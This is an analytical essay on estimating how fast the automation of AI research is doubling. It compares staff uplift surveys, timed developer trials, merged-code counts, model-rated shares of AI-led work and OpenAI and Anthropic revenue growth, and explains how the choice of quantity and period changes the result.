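# Estimating how fast the automation of AI research is doubling from revenue, compute and algorithmic efficiency

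## Deciding what is to double

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making AI systems better, into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems now do a good part of this work, and forecasters want to know how fast that part is growing. They usually express the growth as a doubling time, the number of months in which some measure of automation doubles. Outsiders cannot observe the measure directly, so they estimate its growth from proxies, usually the revenue of AI companies, the stock of AI chips and the efficiency of algorithms.

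The growth rate matters because automated AI research can speed itself up. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loop could compress years of progress into months or less, although diminishing returns and limits on compute (computing capacity) work against it. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself but appears to be strengthening. Estimating when it will be strong enough requires a growth rate, and an error in that rate shifts the estimated date. For example, a milestone four doublings away is eight months off if each doubling takes two months, but twenty months off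 if each takes five.

Experts are far from agreed on how much acceleration to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters judged whether two years could soon bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at 18% even on the supposition that AI systems outdo human researchers on month-long projects. Nor is it safe to wait for full automation and start worrying then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, objects that the company's argument overlooks substantial acceleration before that point. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI capabilities.)

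The best evidence is inside the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only direct evidence from within companies can. Some companies publish such evidence, but they choose what to publish and when. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models to do research. The only argument for using revenue and chip sales is that anyone can track them from public information.

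### Four quantities that could double

The literature uses "automation" in two senses. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use it to mean having AI carry out parts of the research process. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, applies the term to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. A forecaster who switches between defining automation by who does the work and by how fast the work goes will get the growth rate wrong.

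The **automation share** is the fraction of research work that AI does or leads. It cannot exceed 100%, and it depends heavily on how much AI involvement counts as automation. Anthropic rates its own research tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company rated 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026 at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. The share at level 4 could therefore still grow almost fourfold, while the share at level 3 or above could not double.

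**Uplift** is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a worker's output, with 1x meaning no help. It may refer to coding alone or to a researcher's whole job, and the two differ. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives low-confidence guesses of about 1.55x for the whole job at Anthropic and about 1.75x for research engineering. Uplift can also be small even when AI does a large share of the work. In another post, Redwood Research guesses that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of the code may be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. The research organisation Epoch AI treats share and uplift as separate measures in its list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks, where one could extrapolate either the fraction of tasks that AI automates or the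 uplift that researchers get on each task.

**Uplift − 1** is the output that AI adds, as a multiple of unaided output. An engineer with an uplift of 1.25x produces what she would have produced alone plus another 25%, so her uplift − 1 is 0.25. Subtracting 1 removes the human contribution, which no one expects to double.

The **overall research speed-up** is the factor by which AI labour speeds up overall AI progress. It is smaller than uplift because progress also depends on compute for experiments and training, and because once coding is faster, another step limits the pace. At Anthropic that step has been human review of code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly.

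The most explicit estimate of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts a milestone it calls the **Automated Coder**, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used to base the forecast on METR's time horizons, which measure the difficulty of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take skilled humans, but nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift − 1, partly because its value at the milestone is easier to guess and partly because it seems to grow more nearly exponentially as models improve.

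One drawback of uplift is that it has a rough endpoint as a measure of progress towards automated coding, but none for progress beyond that. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an online essay, grades systems by the uplift they give (for example, "3x AIs"), but finds it very unclear what figure would correspond to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

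### From growth rates to doubling times

A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year has a doubling time, in months, of

12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For two readings, *a* and then *b*, taken *m* months apart, the formula becomes *m* × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*). Both versions assume steady exponential growth over the period. The first gives these conversions:

| Growth per year | Doubling time (calculated) |
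|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months |
| 5x | 5.2 months |
| 7x | 4.3 months |
| 10x | 3.6 months |

An error in the growth rate changes the doubling time less when growth is faster. Mistaking 3x a year for 5x shortens the estimated doubling time by 2.4 months, while mistaking 7x for 10x shortens it by only 0.7 months.

A company's **run rate**, or annualized revenue, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2 billion in a month is a run rate of $24 billion. The **compute stock** is the total computing capacity of the AI chips installed at a given time. **Algorithmic efficiency** is the inverse of the training compute that developers need to reach a fixed level of capability, so it has doubled if they need half as much compute as last year. **Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If both factors triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold,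 and its doubling time is 3.8 months, half that of either factor.

Some measures of progress have no useful doubling time. The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each AI model, which Todd describes as a combination of 37 benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so steady exponential growth in effective compute raises the index in a straight line, by about 15 points a year at the growth rate the group assumes. A score of 160 is not twice a score of 80 in any sense that matters here, and using the index to estimate how fast automation doubles requires a further relation between the two.

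### How the choice changes the answer

The AI Futures Project uses surveys of Anthropic's staff in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift grew by a factor of 3.2, so it doubled every 4.2 months. Uplift − 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, so it doubled every 2.0 months. The same two readings therefore give a doubling time about half as long if we measure uplift − 1 instead of uplift.

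As long as uplift − 1 grows exponentially, the momentary doubling time of uplift *U* is that of uplift − 1 multiplied by *U*/(*U* − 1). This multiplier is 5 at an uplift of 1.25x, 2 at 2x and 1.05 at 20x. The two doubling times end up almost the same, but they differ most in the early years, the source of all the present data.

The overall research speed-up gives a third answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and use a standard result from economics to treat such cost shares as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If, for illustration, the elasticity of progress to research labour were a constant one third and the coding uplift applied to all research labour (which overstates AI's effect), the speed-up would have risen only from 1.08x to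 1.59x in the same seven months. At that rate, it would double every 12.5 months.

Anthropic's automation share, measured as the share of work at level 4, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the starting share is counted as 1%, it doubled every 1.3 months.

| Quantity | Start | End | Months | Doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | 1% | 26% | 6 | 1.3 months |
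| Coding uplift − 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 2.0 months |
| Coding uplift | 1.25x | 4x | 7 | 4.2 months |
| Overall research speed-up (illustration) | 1.08x | 1.59x | 7 | 12.5 months |

The longest of these doubling times is almost ten times the shortest. The last three rows use the same two survey results and differ only in the quantity chosen. The share of work led by AI has the shortest doubling time, 1.3 months, but from 26% it can double only 1.9 times before it reaches 100%, which would take two and a half months at that rate. An exponential is the wrong curve for this share because it predicts that AI will lead 104% of the work before the end of the year.

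### A curve for each quantity

An S-shaped logistic curve suits a share better. It starts out almost exponential, is steepest halfway up and flattens towards a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds grow exponentially, where the odds are the share divided by the remainder, *s*/(1 − *s*). Between February and August the odds for Anthropic's level 4 work went from about 0.01 to 0.35, doubling every 1.2 months. If the odds kept doubling at that rate, the share would pass 50% less than two months after the August reading, but would take about nine and a half months to reach 99%. These projections are only arithmetic, because a logistic curve can be fitted through any two rising points, so two points cannot test it.

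The same odds explain why an exponential suits uplift − 1. Suppose a job takes one hour, AI takes over a share *s* of it, and the worker spends no time on that part. She finishes in 1 − *s* hours, so her uplift is 1/(1 − *s*) and uplift − 1 is *s*/(1 − *s*), which is the odds. In this simple case, a logistic curve for the share and an exponential for uplift − 1 are the same assumption. An uplift of 1.25x corresponds to a share of 20%, 4x to 75% and 20x to 95%. Between 75% and 95%, uplift − 1 doubles more than two and a half times while the share grows by only about a third of a doubling, so a forecaster who tracked only the share would think growth had nearly stopped.

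The AI Futures Project instead models the percentage of coding tasks that AI automates as a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%. A ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that humans always remain better at some important coding tasks, which the group finds unrealistic. With the higher ceiling, the share reaches 100% at a definite date. As the share left to humans approaches zero, uplift − 1 grows faster than any exponential and its doubling time shortens. Long before the Automated Coder arrives, the difference from an exponential is small, and the group treats the trend there as approximately exponential.

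Uplift could also grow more slowly than an exponential. The simple case assumed that handing work to AI takes none of the worker's time. If checking the AI's work takes a fifth as long as doing it, uplift can never pass 5x, however large the share of work handed over, and an exponential fitted to the early readings will overshoot badly. One of the Project's forecasters similarly worries that the uplift trend may slow if the trustworthiness of AI systems improves less quickly than their technical skill. A constant doubling time for uplift − 1 is thus a reasonable default for the middle of the transition to automation, though there are known reasons why growth could be faster or slower.

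### What to write down before looking at data

With this much freedom, a forecaster can unknowingly make choices that lead to a number they like. The AI Futures Project reports that its forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their parameters, but that one of them had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift figures. The remedy is to write down the main choices before looking at any results.

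The first step is to choose the quantity and its scope. It can be uplift, either in coding or across the whole job, or the share of work automated at a stated level of autonomy. The choice should match the milestone in question. For the Automated Coder, the quantity is coding uplift − 1. For the pace of AI progress, it is the overall research speed-up, which takes a longer chain of assumptions to estimate.

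The estimate also depends on whether it tracks one company or the whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues put the revenue growth of AI firms at around 3x a year, a doubling time of about 7.6 months, and name Anthropic as an outlier. The AI Futures Project has Anthropic growing at 10x a year for several years, a doubling time of 3.6 months. The Automated Coder is a milestone for the leading company, which is a reason to track that company. But choosing a company because it has just overtaken its rivals selects for unusually fast recent growth. Todd expects that Anthropic's growth might slow to the field's now that it has caught up with OpenAI. If the lead changes partway through, a series for "the leading company" also mixes one firm's growth with the jump to another.

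The period needs exact dates at both ends. Chan, Winter and colleagues date the start of the rise in Anthropic's share to March 2026 rather than February, which shortens the calculated doubling time from 1.3 months to 1.1. The last model in the period also affects the result. The AI Futures Project lengthened its estimated doubling time for uplift − 1 from about 2 months to about 3.5 because the last survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities were above Anthropic's long-run trend. A usable entry would be "coding uplift − 1, at Anthropic, September 2025 to April 2026", with a note on whether the last model was typical of its time.

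## Measuring the speed-up directly

Researchers can measure the speed-up directly by timing people working with and without AI, asking them how much it helps, counting the code they produce, or rating how much of the work AI leads. Published results from 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because AI tools improved a great deal over those two years, but also because the researchers studied different people and measured different things. Estimating a doubling time requires at least two comparable measurements, and few of the researchers measured the same thing twice.

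### Timing developers with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer described a task before starting it, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI on it. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is a coding uplift of 0.84x, so uplift − 1 was negative and repeated doubling could not make it positive.

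METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the earlier trial. When they could use AI, those ten took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These are coding uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include 1x, which would mean no speed-up.

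METR considers its figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with it and twenty without. Her coding uplift over all ten tasks is 38/20, or 1.9x. If she submits only the nine, the trial measures an uplift of 1x.

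The trial also had smaller problems. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something unrelated while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR could have some developers do all their tasks without AI, instead of ruling it out task by task, but expects this would put off even more of them. The better AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it, so trials of this kind will probably be least informative when growth is fastest.

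### Asking workers what AI adds

Surveys are cheaper, and nobody has to give up AI to take part. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they now produce (value). METR asked about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed.

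Speed can exceed value because people use AI for tasks they would never have done by hand. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and gets no help with anything else. Her speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if the website is worth very little. Similarly, Anthropic found that 8.6% of its staff's tasks in its coding tool, Claude Code, were minor fixes that people say they would normally put off. METR argues that value is much closer to what matters for AI progress, though respondents find it harder to judge.

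One of the value questions also covered other years. The median respondent recalled 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. Uplift − 1 for the whole job therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, a doubling time of 6.9 months (calculated). The expected rise from 1 to 1.5 over the next year implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

This series has the advantage that the same people answered the same question about every date, but its starting point is weak. Respondents had to think back a year, to the months when developers in METR's trial overestimated AI's help by 40 percentage points. If the true uplift then was below 1.3x, growth since has been faster than the series suggests. The 2027 figure is a forecast, and METR wants to question the same people again to check such forecasts.

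METR also has doubts about the levels. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) estimates time savings of about 1.5x to 13x from the records of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. The analysis covers only tasks done with the tool, so its author treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift and believes the true uplift is substantially lower.

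### Anthropic's staff surveys

METR found its respondents mostly through GitHub, universities and its own contacts. The AI Futures Project instead relies on surveys that Anthropic publishes in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models.

The starting point of 1.25x comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Seven technical staff each spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Six of them gave numerical estimates of the gain: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%.

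For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code among its staff. Their median estimated gain was 100% and the mean was 220%. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again reports a median of 100% but a mean of 152%, and explains that previous surveys had focused on "superusers".

The 4x comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI, and reports that the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary mean. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

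| Model | Date | Respondents | Median uplift | Mean uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 | 1.25x | 1.38x (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | 2x | 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | fewer than 20 | 2x | 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 130 | not given | about 4x (geometric) |

Any trend drawn through this table combines different groups, methods and averages. The mean fell between November and February even though the newer model was better, which shows how much the choice of respondents can affect the result. Mixing averages matters less. The six numbers for Sonnet 4.5 have a geometric mean of 1.35x, and starting from that instead of the median gives a doubling time for uplift − 1 of 2.3 months rather than 2.0.

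Differences in who answered and how are harder to correct for. According to the AI Futures Project, the Sonnet 4.5 respondents were also among the 30 heaviest users. If so, the starting figure is too high for the staff as a whole, and true growth was faster. But a Slack poll probably gets quicker answers than two hours of deliberate testing, and quick answers may be too high. The Project also treats these figures as coding uplift, whereas Anthropic's staff were judging their productivity more broadly.

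Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that Anthropic has not said what its 4x means. He would define uplift as how many times faster a company's staff would have to work without AI, in everything from coding to meetings, to be as useful as they are now with it. By that definition he thinks 4x is very unlikely, and he believes well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x. If he came to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

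### Two months, three and a half, or five

The AI Futures Project bases its estimate of two months per doubling on the twelvefold rise in uplift − 1, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months. It dates the last survey by the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Anthropic's staff had been using the model since late February. If we date their answers to March, the doubling time falls to 1.7 months.

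The Project corrects for Mythos Preview by replacing the model's release date with the date when a model on the long-run trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score. It takes the trend and the score from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks. The correction lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. At that rate, 3.6 doublings take about 12.5 months, which implies a corrected date of about October 2026, half a year after the actual release.

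This correction is right if the models after Mythos Preview fell back to the old trend, because uplift should then grow at the slower rate, but it removes real growth if they stayed on the steeper trend. In April Anthropic did not know which to expect. It estimated that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the series, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model's capabilities precisely.

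The correction also assumes that uplift depends only on the model's capability. But four of the seven Anthropic staff who tested Sonnet 4.5 attributed most of their gain to Claude Code rather than the better model, and most of those who tested Opus 4.5 would rather have given up the model than Claude Code. Tools improve and users gain practice over time, whatever the model's scores. To the extent that these changes raised uplift, spreading the rise over 12.5 months instead of seven understates how fast uplift grew.

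Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Project, uses a median of five months. Besides using the surveys, he partly defers to his colleague Eli Lifland and to Greenblatt, whose subjective sense is that uplift − 1 is doubling more slowly. Others can check the calculation that raises the estimate from two months to 3.5, but the further increase to five is a judgement about how far to trust that calculation.

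Kokotajlo estimates that coding uplift is now 2x and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift − 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. That would take 8.5 months at two months per doubling, 15 months at 3.5 and 21 months at five. If the surveys were right and coding uplift were already 4x, reaching 20x at five months per doubling would take 13 months instead of 21.

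### Whether a constant bias cancels out

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. It argues that this does not affect the trend unless the bias has been growing significantly. The argument is exactly right for one kind of bias. If people always report twice the true value of uplift − 1, the true values are 0.125 and 1.5, and the second is still 12 times the first. For other kinds of constant bias the doubling time changes:

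| Constant bias in the surveys | True start | True end | Doubling time of uplift − 1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Uplift − 1 twice too high | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| Uplift too high by 0.1 | 1.15x | 3.9x | 1.6 months |
| Uplift too high by a fifth | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months |
| Uplift too high by 0.4 | 0.85x | 3.6x | undefined |

Subtracting a fixed overstatement removes a larger share of a small reading than of a large one, so true growth is faster than it looks. The last row uses a gap as large as the one METR found in early 2025, which puts the true starting point below 1x. None of these biases makes the doubling time longer, because that would require the overstatement to grow over time.

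There is some reason to think the survey bias grew. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's median of 1.25x was only slightly above the 1.04x and 1.22x that METR timed. By April 2026 the survey figure was 4x, while Greenblatt's guess for research engineering at Anthropic was about 1.75x. If both the 1.25x and the 1.75x are correct, uplift − 1 tripled in seven months, which is a doubling time of 4.4 months. This calculation compares different people and relies on a low-confidence guess, but it shows how much a growing bias could affect the estimated doubling time.

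The gap between speed and value would make this kind of bias grow. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including those that are only worth doing because AI makes them quick. In the earlier example, a person spends a tenth of her week on a nearly worthless website. When AI makes that work 3 times as fast, her speed-up over the week is 1.2x. When it makes the work 30 times as fast, her speed-up is 3.9x. Her reported uplift − 1 has grown more than fourteenfold, from 0.2 to 2.9, though she produces hardly anything more of value.

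METR's results allow a rough estimate of the effect. In its early-2025 trial, people did not seem to change their tasks because of AI, so speed and value probably rose together. By spring 2026, the median speed-up minus 1 was 2, while the value figures minus 1 were between 0.4 and 1, so speed overstated the gain in value by a factor of two to five. If the same gap opened at Anthropic between the two surveys, the twelvefold rise shrinks to between 2.4-fold and sixfold, and the doubling time becomes 2.7 to 5.5 months. Also applying the correction for Mythos Preview would lengthen it to about five to ten months, which puts Kokotajlo's figure of five months near the fast end. This assumes that there was no gap in September 2025 and that Anthropic's staff resemble METR's respondents. If either assumption is wrong, the true doubling time is probably shorter.

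### Working back from merged code

Counting code avoids relying on people's beliefs about their own productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged, on average, eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this implies for a researcher's whole job.

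His simplest model is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

*Y* = *C*^β × *R*^(1 − β)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* the amount of code, *R* the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β the share of time that went to coding before AI. Suppose that AI multiplies code by *M* and leaves everything else unchanged. The new output is (*MC*)^β × *R*^(1 − β). Dividing by the old output cancels *C* and *R*, and the researcher's uplift is

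*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Kwa chose 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. Small changes in β change the researcher's uplift considerably, to 2.3x at 0.4 and 3.5x at 0.6. If coding took only a third of the time, the uplift would be exactly 2x.

An obvious objection is that more code may be of little use without more of everything else. Kwa tests this with a more general formula that contains an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are nearly useless without the other. When σ is high, they are like butter and margarine. The Cobb–Douglas case is σ = 1. Let *g* be the coding uplift, meaning how much more code a person writes in an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive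 way, then

*U* = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

With *M* fixed at 8, each value of σ determines both *g* and *U*. Kwa's solutions for β = 0.5 include these:

| σ | Coding uplift (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
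| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column hardly changes, because the two unknowns offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time from coding to other research, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest gain per hour is enough. Very low values of σ are also implausible, because they imply that Anthropic's researchers now spend 3.5% of their time coding, which hardly anyone would believe.

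It is partly luck that σ barely affects the uplift when *M* is 8. Close to σ = 1, the effect of σ on ln *U* is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4. At *M* = 4.4, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 lowers the researcher's uplift from 2.2x to about 2.0x (calculated), a spread of over a tenth.

AI may use more lines for the same job, so 8 times as much code is quite possibly equivalent to only 4.4 times as much code written without AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI. Kwa takes 1.83x as a central estimate, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, and taking the square root gives an estimate of 2.09x. If AI also helps more with low-stakes code than with code where mistakes are costly, his estimate falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

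Researchers may also write code that is barely worth having, such as a web page for viewing one experiment, or write more code just because it has become fun. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives these possibilities more weight. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5x, and "the argument falls apart". The square root of 2.5 is about 1.58, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for the whole job.

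Kwa still thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central figure. He points out that his model assumes AI has no effect on other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83x figure would rise to 3.22x. These figures are for a researcher's output, not the overall research speed-up.

Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months as a contributor, so the average could also change because different people are coding. An outsider can avoid some of this problem by following a narrower group. Epoch AI concentrated on 41 official collaborators, out of 497 contributing accounts, when it studied the public repository for OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

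Unlike the staff surveys, the code figures come from one company counting in one way, quarter after quarter. Kwa gives three of them, and his formula turns each into a researcher's uplift:

| Quarter | Code per contributor, 2021–2024 = 1 | Researcher's uplift (calculated) | Researcher's uplift if AI code is 1.83 times as long (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.58x | 1.17x |
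| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.41x | 1.78x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.83x | 2.09x |

Without correcting for wordiness, the researcher's uplift − 1 rose from 0.58 to 1.83 in six months, doubling every 3.6 months. That is very close to the AI Futures Project's corrected figure, but the Project estimates coding uplift. In the Cobb–Douglas case, coding uplift equals the rise in code, so coding uplift − 1 rose from 1.5 to 7, doubling every 2.7 months.

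Most of the growth came in the first half of the period. The researcher's uplift − 1 had a doubling time of 2.3 months up to the first quarter of 2026, and eight months after that. The last of the three data points may cover only the first half of its quarter, in which case growth slowed less. Three points are too few to distinguish a slowdown from one exceptional quarter, and Kwa associates the jump in the first quarter of 2026 with Mythos Preview, the model for which the Project makes its correction.

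The wordiness of AI code affects the trend as well as the level. If AI code was 1.83 times the normal length throughout, the doubling time is 2.2 months instead of 3.6, so this is another constant bias that does not cancel out. If AI code was of normal length at the end of 2025 and grew to 1.83 times that by mid-2026, the doubling time is 6.6 months. Kwa thinks this late change is unlikely, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025 and the newer models are not much wordier. Anthropic could settle this by comparing how many lines its employees and its models write for the same function.

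### Rating the work that AI leads

Anthropic's index of AI-led research, the level 4 share that reached 26% in August 2026, uses a single scale over six months and does not require employees to imagine working without AI. But Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model may overrate work done by itself or a closely related model, and if a newer model rates more generously than an older one, the share can rise with no change in the work. Having both people and each new model rate a fixed sample of tasks would reveal such a shift in the ratings.

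If the share was under 1% in February, the raters could have wrongly credited AI with leading no more than 1% of the work at that time. But such a low starting figure makes the growth rate hard to estimate precisely. If the share started at 0.5% rather than 1%, it doubled every 1.1 months instead of every 1.3.

The index implies a smaller gain than the staff surveys do. If AI took over 26% of the work without using any human time and didn't help with the rest, the uplift for the whole job would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35x. The true figure should be higher because AI also does large pieces of the work that people direct closely, though the time they spend supervising lowers it. The index and the April survey's 4x can both be right only if AI helps a great deal with work it does not lead.

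## Estimating from revenue growth

Forecasters use revenue growth as a proxy for the growth of automation because much of the work customers pay AI companies for is coding, which also takes up much of AI researchers' time. As AI gets better at coding, customers should buy more AI and the companies should be able to automate more of their own research. The reasoning fits Anthropic best, since much of its growth comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

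Revenue also has an advantage over staff surveys, because a customer who overestimates what AI does for her wastes money and has a reason to notice, while an employee who makes the same mistake loses nothing.

To make the estimate, a forecaster first chooses one company, or several whose revenues she adds together. She then picks a start date and an end date, and finds revenue figures for both that use the same accounting. The two-reading formula used earlier for uplift then gives the doubling time.

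### OpenAI and Anthropic combined

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, adds up the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to make up most of the market for the most advanced AI.

| Period | Combined run rate at start | At end | Growth per year | Doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1x | 7.4 months |
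| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7x | 5.4 months |
| 2026, to August | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5x | 4.1 months |

The last row covers only part of a year. Revenue grew 3.5-fold in about seven and a half months, equivalent to 7.5-fold in a year. The Anthropic figure in the sum is from the end of July, and if we date the whole sum to then, the doubling time falls to 3.9 months.

Growth was faster in each period than in the one before, but it may have been slowing during 2026. You and Bye note that the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again, though they warn against taking such rough figures literally.

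Later figures also suggest that growth has slowed. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts it at $81 billion at the end of October. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. If it was also $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined run rate was $131 billion, which lengthens the doubling time since the start of the year from 4.1 months to 4.7.

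### Each company alone

The two companies have grown at very different rates. OpenAI's run rate was $20 billion at the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic's was $9 billion.

| | Start of 2026 | August 2026 | Doubling time to August (calculated) | End of October 2026 | Doubling time to October (calculated) |
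|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20 billion | $40 billion | 7.5 months | $50 billion | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | 2.5 months | $81 billion | 3.2 months |
| Both | $30 billion | $105 billion | 4.1 months | $131 billion | 4.7 months |

OpenAI's revenue alone gives a doubling time more than twice as long as Anthropic's alone. You and Bye prefer to use the two companies' combined revenue because Anthropic was catching up with a larger rival, and some of its growth may have come at OpenAI's expense. If customers worth $5 billion had switched from OpenAI to Anthropic at the start of the year, Anthropic's revenue would have risen by more than half without any improvement in AI.

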